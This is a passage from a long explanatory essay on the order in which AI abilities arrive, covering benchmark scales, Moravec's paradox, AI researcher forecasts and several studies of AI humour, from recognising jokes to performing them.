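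The Epoch index produces distances as well as an order, but the distances depend on the curve in its formula, so the index still has this problem. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit each. On a straight line, the first rise would be about 1.5 times as large as the second. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve did. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

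A perfect Guttman scale has the same limitation. If every system passes all tasks up to some point in a fixed order and fails the rest, the results show which systems are ahead but not how far apart the tasks are in difficulty.

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. That is a reasonable convention for a chart, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm it. METR's time horizon has a real unit, minutes, but treating minutes as a direct measure of capability leads to an odd conclusion. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which would make that one update a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same rise is 1.3 doublings.

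The problem also affects apparent changes of speed. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. Lewis points out that benchmarks released from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and that many tested the mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning that new models were getting better at. Part of the acceleration might therefore come from the tests. Lewis considers this far from proved, and the models may really have improved faster too.

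Some claims about steps don't need a unit of ability. Whether a system beats a stated group of people on a stated test depends only on order, so the answer is the same on every scale. A consequence threshold can use the units of the consequence, such as money or hours of work. To find a mechanism threshold, a researcher would have to look inside the system. People knew that water froze at a definite point long before they had a good temperature scale, because they could see the ice.

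## Which abilities were expected last, and which came last?

A statistician can look for a shared order of difficulty only after the scores have been collected. Old predictions offer a different test, because the people who made them couldn't adjust the order to fit the results. Enough time has passed to check several of these predictions.

### Chess and poetry

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. His answer, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, was that there might be, but only if they had general intelligence, and they would then be as temperamental as people. Such a program, if invited to play, might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." So Hofstadter did not expect unbeatable chess programs to arrive before programs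 that could hold a conversation.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) reports that the machine examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen turns. It had no abilities outside chess and contained very little knowledge about the game. Davis, writing after Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

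Hofstadter had predicted that a machine would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the best player in the world without it. Davis accepted that the prediction had failed but thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it. Davis concluded that a reasoner who can do this is far more adaptable than one who can't. That is plausible, but Hofstadter's prediction was about what it takes to win at chess, not about adaptability.

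Hofstadter later dismissed chess in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an excerpt from a profile of him. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says, arguing that its success reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. This is a fair point from someone who studies human thought, but it is also a retreat from his earlier view that chess required general intelligence. By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind again, this time about deep learning (the method behind today's chatbots), and said that AI terrified him.

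His pairing of chess and conversation has since failed in the other direction too. Chatbots can discuss poetry at length, but Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) found in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that leading models from late 2025 could not reliably build a web page with three simple chess puzzles from a single request. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but usually set up positions that the rules of chess don't allow.

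### AI-complete tasks

Hofstadter was in effect calling championship chess *AI-complete*. Researchers use this term for a task they think only a system with general intelligence could do. They borrowed it from the theory of computation, where a problem is "complete" for a class if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in that class.

Many people expected translation to be one of the last abilities to arrive. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small" into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy, which is masculine in French, or the suitcase, which is feminine. That requires knowing that a small suitcase, rather than a small trophy, would cause this problem. Other sentences depend on other facts, so it seemed that a good translator would need to know about nearly everything.

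In the theory of computation, proving that a problem is complete requires a procedure that turns every other problem in the class into that one. Nobody had such a procedure for chess, since there is no way to turn a request for a poem into a chess position. The argument that chess was complete rested on how people play it. They use strategy, imagination and a sense of what the opponent wants, but Deep Blue won by another method.

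Open-ended conversation has a much better claim to being AI-complete, because a questioner can include any written task in it, such as a chess problem, a contract or a proof. A system that answered everything as well as an expert would have every ability that can be tested in writing. But this argument applies only to conversation at that standard. The chatbots of 2023 conversed quite well while failing at many of the tasks a questioner might set. So a task can be AI-complete at the highest standard even though a system with large gaps in its abilities can do it at a lower one.

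Under the threshold model, AI-complete tasks should all be solved at about the same time. Championship chess, usable translation and driving in traffic arrived years or decades apart, so at most one of them could have marked the threshold, and probably none did.

### Why a task stops looking intelligent

People tend to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Hardly anyone would call a calculator intelligent now, but Moravec recalls that the first computers to outdo people at arithmetic were hailed as "giant brains" and inspired the first generation of AI researchers.

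He gives two reasons for the change. The machines turned out to be stupid at everything else, which lowered people's opinion of what they did well. People also do long sums on paper, one small step at a time, so they can see that the process is mechanical. They can't see the steps behind a good chess move in the same way, and they describe it with words like "strategy" and "insight".

On this account, whether a machine looks intelligent depends partly on how much the observer knows about its workings. Kasparov said he saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while the engineers who built it saw a large database and great speed. Moravec expected engineers to be the last people to admit that advanced robots have minds.

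Critics often say people are moving the goalposts when they stop treating an ability as a test of general intelligence once a machine has it. Sometimes that is true, but sometimes people are responding to evidence. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that championship chess required broad understanding. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, which was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

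The habit of discounting each ability as soon as a machine has it distorts lists of the abilities expected last, because whatever remains will always look like the essence of intelligence. This may be partly why humour and self-awareness appear at the end of such lists. The remedy is to name the test in advance, as Hofstadter did, and then accept the result.

### Moravec's landscape

Moravec proposed a different order. He had noticed that computers could do many things that take people years of study, such as sums and chess, but could barely do many things that small children can do, such as crossing a room or picking up a cup. This observation is known as *Moravec's paradox*.

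Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood slowly covering this landscape. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and, at the current rate, would cover the peaks within another half century.

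The height of each place reflects how good people are at the task. Moravec attributes this to evolution, which made people strong at whatever mattered for survival over a very long time and left them weak at other things. Seeing feels effortless because a large, highly developed part of the nervous system handles it, while arithmetic feels hard because people do it with equipment that evolved for other purposes.

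He tried to put numbers on this, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 100 trillion instructions per second to match it. He estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than one instruction per second. If both estimates are right, people use less than a hundred-trillionth of the brain's capacity when they do sums, which helps explain why machines overtook them at arithmetic first.

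Moravec's argument is weakest in linking computing power to ability. In a comment published with the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on fast computers. Other fields might be limited by how much a program knows. Progress in hardware since then supports Hanson's objection. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030, and the best consumer graphics cards already perform roughly that many operations, but this has not made robots good at housework.

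### Theorems and laundry in 2026

AI has now advanced well into mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof a day later. The proof is 17 million lines of code long.

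"Theorem proving", though, covers tasks of such different difficulty that it has no single place in the order in which abilities arrive. Moravec mentions a program that in 1996 proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Thirty years passed between that proof and this one, and in that time machines learned to translate, write essays and drive.

The most quoted figure for the peaks comes from *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI by Stanford University's institute HAI, which says robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. Margondai and colleagues repeat the figure in nearly the same words. It appears to come from simulation rather than from physical robots. The likely source is a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, whose designers asked people which chores they would like a robot to do and then built 1,000 such activities in simulated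 homes. In a 2025 contest on the benchmark, the best team completed 12.4% of the tasks in full and scored about 26% with credit for partly finished tasks.

Stanford HAI contrasts this with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, and attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. But RLBench is a simulation too. As with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, much of the gap could come from length. If a chore consisted of 19 short actions, and a robot did each one correctly 89.4% of the time, it would finish the whole chore with probability

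0.894^19 ≈ 0.12.

This is only a rough guide because the two benchmarks tested different systems. Still, the low figure could come from many small errors adding up rather than from one missing ability.

Evidence from physical robots agrees with the simulations but is more varied. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the best available robots for a range of jobs in February 2026.

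| Task | What robots could do |
|---|---|
| Picking items in a warehouse | in commercial use, over 99% reliable |
| Folding laundry and tidying | reasonably reliable, even in unfamiliar homes, but not yet widely sold |
| Cooking | single skills, such as grilling meat, but no complete recipe for pasta or salad |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | no attempt at the full task |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | one robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |

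Moravec was right that skilled handwork would come late, but less right about the other abilities he expected last. Robots that find their way around are already in commercial use, and by late 2025 Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week. He also expected machines to talk as intelligently as any human on any subject only once they had mastered the hardest abilities. Chatbots fall short of that standard, but they could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject well before a robot could reliably wash dishes.

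Another of his expectations failed more clearly. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) suggested that robots might follow a path loosely parallel to animal evolution, with reptile-like senses and movement possible after about a decade. Moravec later argued that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce conscious reasoning without the unconscious skills beneath it. Language models did more or less that, learning to reason from text without a reptile stage.

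### Evolution or training data?

Mineault and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the uneven profile. They think AI improves quickly where there is plenty of training data and a good way to score the results, and slowly where there is not. They adapt a table that sorts abilities into three tiers:

- **Highly developed in AI:** seeing, recognising faces, processing sound, understanding and producing language.
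- **Partly developed:** planning, logical reasoning, working memory, coordinating movement.
- **Rarely explored:** touch, lifelong learning, empathy, self-reflection, switching flexibly between approaches.

The supply of training data explains these tiers better than evolutionary age alone. Vision and hearing are hundreds of millions of years old and language is very recent, yet all three are in the top tier. The internet is full of pictures, recordings and text, but it has almost no record of how things feel to the touch. A shortage of data would also explain the slow progress of robots. Stanford HAI notes that a language model can learn from billions of pages, whereas each piece of robot training data requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation.

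The tiers are partly a judgement about what researchers have worked on, so they can't prove that data is the cause. The two explanations also overlap. People rarely write down how they hold an egg, because evolution and some practice have made it automatic. The skills that Moravec expected to come last often leave the least data for a model to learn from.

They do lead to different forecasts. If the main obstacle is data, a company that recorded millions of hours of people doing housework could move dishwashing up the order within a few years.

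### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on the subject. In October 2023, the researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The organisers' page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists a 15% response rate and a $50 reward for taking part.

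Survey respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories, if it chose to, could build a system for the task in less than a year. Each person answered for four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

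The first tasks in the resulting order were writing simple Python code and writing a good history essay for a high-school class. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These were the last six, in order:

1. Work out the equations that govern a virtual world.
2. Replicate a published machine-learning study.
3. Install the electrical wiring in a new house.
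4. Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference.
5. Routinely produce and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals.
6. Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The researchers had expected machines to do the last task even later than 2047, the year they expected machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. These forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since human workers hadn't solved most of these problems either. The proof came three years after the survey.

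The proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's wording, which requires a system to solve the problem "without more input from humans". *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches. But Alpöge said that Claude was far ahead near the end, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof. A forecaster who had expected this task to come last would have been very surprised.

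Folding laundry was 24th, in the middle of the list and well ahead of the advanced mathematics. The survey required folding as well and as fast as a typical employee in a clothing shop. Rivière and Denain found that robots in general were still 3 to 10 times slower than people in February 2026. So robots probably still didn't meet the laundry standard by the end of 2026, while AI had very nearly done the last task on the list. The researchers had placed both mathematics and house wiring near the end, but only the mathematics came earlier than they expected.

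The later surveys put 15 of the 18 tasks repeated from the 2016 survey further in the future than that survey had. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 repeated tasks moved closer, and the average across all 32 moved one year closer. The survey's curves start from the present, so it had no good way to record that something had already happened, and even a task that chatbots could arguably do in 2023 received a date in the future.

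### All tasks, but not all jobs

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. They told both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be possible rather than what employers would adopt.

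| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap at the 50% mark is 69 years. It should be close to zero, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that outperforms surgeons at every task can do their job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about occupations differed from answers about tasks. People asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's job may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. The type of late job they named most often was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. Stanford HAI reports that AI has since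 gone from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software.

The form of the question also affected the answers. People who gave years for fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of "all tasks" in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected it in 34. Since wording alone can move an answer by 17 or 69 years, small differences between neighbouring tasks in the list mean very little. The surveys are better evidence of what researchers found hard to imagine than of the order in which abilities will arrive.

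### The order of childhood

A different prediction comes from child psychology. Jean Piaget held that children pass through four stages in a fixed order. Babies learn through their senses and movements, and discover that an object still exists when they can't see it. Young children learn to use words and symbols. From about seven they can reason logically about concrete things, and understand, for example, that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change how much there is. From about eleven they can also reason abstractly. Later psychologists argued that infants start with more knowledge than Piaget thought, including some "core knowledge" of objects, numbers and other people's goals.

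AI has not developed in this order, which implies that a machine capable of abstract reasoning should already have every earlier ability. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Stanford HAI reports that the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. These results show that the field reached the last stage with gaps in the earlier ones, though they come from different tests and may involve different models, so they don't show that a single system skipped a stage. Video models were also only beginning to capture how objects behave at about the time that language models were winning medals in mathematics.

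Machines also learn from very different material than children do. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Children also handle everyday objects such as cups long before they read about them, whereas a language model reads about cups without ever handling one.

A direct test would have to rule out recall, because Piaget's experiments are in psychology textbooks and a model asked about the two glasses might just remember the answer. A tester could change the story so that some of the water spills, and see whether the model still answers that the amounts are equal. The tester should also use pictures as well as words, and compare copies of the model saved at different points in training to see which ability came first.

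### Has any predicted order held?

No detailed prediction of the order has held up. Hofstadter's placed some abilities too early and others too late, and the surveyed researchers expected the last task to be one that AI has already almost done. Neither animal evolution nor childhood has been a good guide to what language models learn first.

A rough version of Moravec's order has been the most accurate. Arithmetic came first, then chess, and skilled handwork is not yet fully automated. This is a success, since many people in 1998 would have guessed that household chores were easier to automate than research mathematics. But a random ordering of three items has a one-in-six chance of being right, and Moravec's order doesn't hold when the list includes conversation, vision and driving.

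## Is humour one of the last abilities to arrive?

Humour often appears on lists of what machines will do last, including one written before any machine could hold a conversation. Whether it belongs on those lists depends on what "humour" means. Recognising a joke, explaining one, writing one and performing for an audience are different abilities, and AI systems have got further with some than others.

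### Who put humour near the end?

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Turing disagreed, and thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. The list is in no particular order, and machines now learn from experience and use words properly, so humour's inclusion is weak evidence that humour is hard.

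In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people could build a working artificial brain, humour included, by 2029. He said computers would already be superior to us if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, but people were still better at being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly, which he called "the cutting edges of human intelligence". CNNMoney's *Computers will overtake us when they learn to love* reports that he repeated both the claim and the date in 2016. But computers had not mastered logical thinking in 2013 either. They could carry out logical steps very quickly but were mostly poor at working out which steps to take.

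Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of AI, went further in 2025. In *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one*, he suggests that humour may be one of the last skills in which people still beat machines. A great joke by an AI system might then be the missing "fire alarm" for AGI, a signal that it has arrived. He accepts that language models have long been able to explain jokes, but says they can't write new ones as good as a top comedian's. His example of machine humour, a remark that horses go to "Hayvard", comes from Google's 2020 chatbot Meena, which was already five years old when he wrote.

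### One skill or many?

The usual argument for placing humour late is that it needs many other abilities at once. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) lists several: setting up an expectation and breaking it, knowing what the audience knows, and judging timing and tone.

A cartoon from the New Yorker's weekly caption contest shows how these combine. It depicts people with enormous coffee mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, a reader has to notice that the mugs are too big, remember that people put milk in coffee, and work out that a mug this size might need a whole cow's worth. The writer also had to guess that readers would work this out themselves, since explaining the joke would spoil it. This combination of demands helps explain why some researchers have called humour AI-complete.

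If a joke fails whenever one of these ingredients is missing, humour can't arrive before the slowest of them, but other abilities may arrive later still. Children learn long division after subtraction and multiplication because it needs both, and they then go on to learn much more mathematics. Comforting a friend or selling a car also takes shared knowledge, a sense of the listener and good timing, yet few people would say that selling cars is the last ability a mind acquires.

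On the rival view, humour is a craft whose techniques a person or machine can learn. According to one popular theory, a joke breaks an expectation and then offers a second way of seeing things in which the surprise makes sense. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, used this theory to train an openly available AI model. They gave it discussions among caption writers, then worked examples of how to reason about a cartoon, and finally rewards for good answers. The model picked the preferred caption from a pair 56% of the time before training, barely better than guessing, and 76% of the time afterwards.

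*HumorRank* (2026) found something similar for writing jokes. Among nine models, humour quality depended on mastery of comic techniques as well as on size, and small models with special training matched much larger ones. One weakness is that the judges were mostly other language models, which often differ from people in what they find funny.

This is good evidence that training can improve humour directly, without first improving general intelligence. It doesn't show that humour is independent of other abilities, because the model that Vural and colleagues trained could already read, recognise objects and follow a story. Without those abilities, the training in humour would have been useless.

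### Recognising a joke

The first task in a bet about AI between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage includes knowing when to laugh, which is part of recognising humour. The best-known tests of humour in AI use the New Yorker caption contest, in which readers send in thousands of captions for a cartoon, editors choose three finalists and readers vote for a winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks. In the matching task, a model has to pick a cartoon's caption from five, four of which belong to other cartoons. In the ranking task, it has to choose between a finalist and an entry that didn't make the final. The third task is to explain the joke.

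Vural and colleagues later used the matching and ranking tasks with newer models and different people.

| Test-taker | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4, given written descriptions of the cartoons | 84.5% | 73% |
| Three people in the original study | 94% | 84% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83% | 63% |
| Vural and colleagues' largest trained model | 69% | 76% |
| 21 non-experts in the later study | 53% | 66% |
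| One expert caption writer | 100% | 100% |

(For GPT-4 and the original three people, the ranking column covers finalists chosen by the crowd.)

The two groups of ordinary people differ by 41 percentage points on matching, and o3 scores well below one group and far above the other. Two of the three people in the original study were among its authors and the third knew the project, so they were probably more familiar with this kind of cartoon than the 21 non-experts. A claim that AI has or hasn't reached human level at recognising jokes means little unless it specifies which people AI is being compared with.

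Even an expert on the contest can have different taste from the people voting in it, and the ranking task counts this difference as error. In a harder version of the task, one caption came from the crowd's top ten and the other from around 1,000th place. The expert preferred the crowd's choice only 60% of the time, while o3 did so 69% of the time. When one caption ranked in the 30s and the other in the 300s, the expert's score fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. In the original study, GPT-4 was also slightly better than the three people at predicting the magazine editors' choices, by 68% to 65%.

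Fettach and colleagues tested newer models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card available, often a rude one. Each model saw the same prompt and ten cards as a real player. The researchers used 4,947 rounds and ran each one twice with the cards in a different order. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the player's card most often, followed by Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash, and then DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2. All five did so between 13% and 18% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and a simple method based on how popular each card was with players gave 19%.

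These scores are low, but nobody knows what a good score would be. If only 20% of players would choose the most popular card in a round, no judge could match a randomly chosen player more than 20% of the time in that round. The data include only one player's choice per round, so Fettach and colleagues couldn't measure how often two people would agree. Their more informative result is that the models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, much more often than they agreed with people. Some of this agreement came from shared preferences for certain topics, such as bodily functions. Some models also had habits unrelated to humour. DeepSeek's model favoured the third card in the list, and Grok favoured the last.

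A Japanese study suggests that averaging over people is part of the problem. It used votes from *oogiri*, a game in which players give witty answers to a prompt. ZDNet Korea's *AI 유머 취향 분석했더니... ‘긴 글’과 ‘은어’ 좋아해* reports that the researchers sorted 276 regular voters into seven groups by taste. Three groups liked self-deprecating jokes, which another group particularly disliked. The researchers then scored how well each AI model's taste matched people's, with negative numbers meaning a mismatch. GPT-5.1 scored −0.22 against voters as a whole but 0.57 against one of the groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.26 and 0.52, so both models' tastes matched those of some people. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), another oogiri study, found that models also make a plainer mistake, giving overly high marks to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt.

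### Explaining a joke

Language models could explain jokes early on. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked the ChatGPT of early 2023 to explain 25 jokes, and 23 of its explanations were sound. For example, it could explain that "problems" means both exercises and troubles in a joke about a maths book with "too many problems". But these were old jokes, so its training data may have included explanations of them. When given a broken joke, about a cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", it invented a pun on "categorized" instead of saying that the joke made no sense.

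New Yorker captions are a harder test because many rely on an indirect link between words and picture. A member of Hessel and colleagues' team wrote explanations of the captions, and crowd workers compared them with GPT-4's without knowing which were the machine's. The workers preferred the human explanation in 68% of pairs. When GPT-4 failed, it had often misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one remarks that he isn't a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 thought the hole was the modern building.

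Models improved quickly at explaining humour. Given the same five examples, GPT-4 beat GPT-3 in 93% of pairs. Neither model had special training in humour for this comparison, so the improvement presumably came from better general language skills and knowledge. This supports the view that explaining humour draws on many abilities.

Explanations of jokes are also easier to grade than funniness. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), a model explains a caption, and a second model checks whether the explanation includes the one element the joke depends on. Two people who disagree about whether the cow caption is funny can still agree that an explanation has to mention milk.

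### Writing a joke

The early evidence on writing appears contradictory. Jentzsch and Kersting repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke, and over 90% of the 1,008 jokes it told came from the same set of 25. It told 140 times the joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". All 25 were existing jokes available online.

Later that year, *How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024) compared the humour of ChatGPT 3.5 with that of 105 members of the public. Both had to invent funny meanings for acronyms, fill in blanks (such as the worst activity for a first date) and describe a bad experience in an insulting way. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of the answers on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing who or what had written them.

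| Task | Share of human writers whom ChatGPT beat |
|---|---|
| Acronyms | 73% |
| Filling in blanks | 63% |
| Insults | 87% |

ChatGPT's average rating was 2.63, against 2.20 for the people. Gorenz and Schwarz also compared it with *The Onion*, a satirical news site with professional writers. They showed ChatGPT 50 of the site's headlines about local life and asked for 20 more in the same style. A group of 217 students gave *The Onion*'s headlines an average of 2.49 and ChatGPT's 2.37, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

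The two studies used the same generation of ChatGPT, so their results differed mainly because their prompts did. A person asked out of the blue for "a joke" will probably also repeat one they know, whereas a specific prompt with examples gives a writer something to work with. Repetition was still a real weakness, because a person would notice that they had already told the scarecrow joke 139 times.

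ChatGPT's victory over the public was modest. The human writers received $2.58 for nine jokes, so they may not have done their best work, and both average ratings were below the middle of the scale. The result against *The Onion* is more impressive, although a headline is only one sentence and the model had 50 good ones to imitate.

Other early studies were less favourable. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), stories by language models scored lower on humour than on any other quality, but human writers also did worse on it than on most other qualities. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) found that models were poor at writing humour but better than crowd workers at *removing* it from a satirical headline. The researchers suspected that the way models learn was responsible. A model trained to predict likely words tends to produce sensible ones, whereas a punchline has to be surprising. This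 is plausible, but such training can't make humour impossible if the same kind of training produced headlines that students liked about as much as *The Onion*'s.

More recent contests have mostly compared AI systems with one another. In a 2026 competition called MWAHAHA, systems had to write jokes about news headlines or jokes that included two given words. People then voted between pairs of jokes. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that planned each joke, wrote 12 versions, criticised them and chose the best, with help from a library of 98 jokes. In English it tied for first place with eight other systems, including the organisers' baseline, an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

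The competition used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one system's rating is d points higher than another's, its jokes should win a vote with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The elaborate entry did best in Spanish, where it led the baseline by 42 points, equivalent to winning about 56% of votes. Even this lead was within the margin of error, so the elaborate design added little to what a good general model could already do. Unlike the results from special training, this counts against treating humour as a separate craft.

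Writing many jokes helps only if the writer can tell which is best. Suppose one joke in ten is good. The chance that at least one of 12 jokes is good is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%, but a writer who chose among them at random would tell a good joke only 10% of the time. The entry described in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which also tied for first in English, therefore concentrated on predicting the audience's preferences. Human comedians solve the same problem by trying out material. Infobae's *Cómo un método de taller literario logró mejorar la creatividad* (2026) describes an experiment at George Mason University that copied this process with 35 AI agents, five of them performers and the rest critics or audience members. In more than 70% of comparisons, human judges preferred scripts written after group discussion to those written without it.

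### Performing for an audience

A comedian has to perform jokes as well as write them. Vanessa Pope and colleagues at King's College London recorded two professional comedians on tour. According to ScienceBlog's *The Science of the Pause*, the more established one repeated nearly 40% of the material exactly from night to night, including hesitations that sounded spontaneous. A joke about Scooby-Doo drew laughter between 23% and 63% of the time, depending on the night. The comedian kept the timing of the words steady but varied the gaps between them to suit the audience. When an exchange with the audience added 20 seconds, she ended the routine earlier.

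None of the written tests measures this kind of adjustment, but an experiment called *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) comes closer. ZDNet Korea's *AI 코미디언이 인간보다 더 웃기다고?* reports that 32 people watched two AI comedians perform for about 7 to 12 minutes each and pressed keys to laugh or clap. One was a GPT model with simple instructions to host a show and tell jokes. The other joked about being a machine, saying for example that three robot vacuum cleaners had rejected it, and paused for four seconds after each punchline. The audience found the second comedian funnier and complained that the first one rushed from joke to joke.

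The experiment changed the material and the timing together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no human comedian for comparison. And a fixed four-second pause is much cruder than what Pope's comedians did, because it lasts the same time whether the audience is laughing loudly or silent.

AI-generated performers can already attract an audience with somebody else's jokes. The Standard's *Not funny* reports on social media personas that perform routines stolen from real comedians. One had over 230,000 Instagram followers before it was removed. Follower counts are poor evidence of comic skill, because some of the appeal was clearly sexual and one comedian complained that a persona had ruined his punchline. But these accounts do show that writing and delivery can be separated, since the machine supplied a face and voice for jokes that people had written.

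### Difficulty, measurement or the standard of comparison?

Some of AI's difficulty with humour is real. In Castanet's *Can AI ever be funny?*, comedians who use AI said in 2026 that they still write the jokes themselves and leave the pictures and voices to AI. Michelle Robinson, who studies comedy at the University of North Carolina, said that AI systems know the basic grammar of jokes but seem unable to judge how provocative to be at a given moment. That fits the finding that models prefer different cards from people. However, the newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

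The lack of an agreed measure matters at least as much. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance. *Getting Serious about Humor* asked people to rate tweets that earlier readers had labelled humorous, and the new readers found only 48% of them humorous. Gorenz and Schwarz cite a study in which the same written jokes seemed funnier to readers who thought they came from the comedian Chris Rock. Humour has no equivalent of a computer-checked proof, which mathematicians have to accept, so it can stay on the list of unsolved problems as long as some people don't find the jokes funny.

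The lack of a reliable score for jokes makes progress in humour hard to measure. It would also slow that progress if, as Mineault and colleagues argue, AI improves fastest where developers can score the results.

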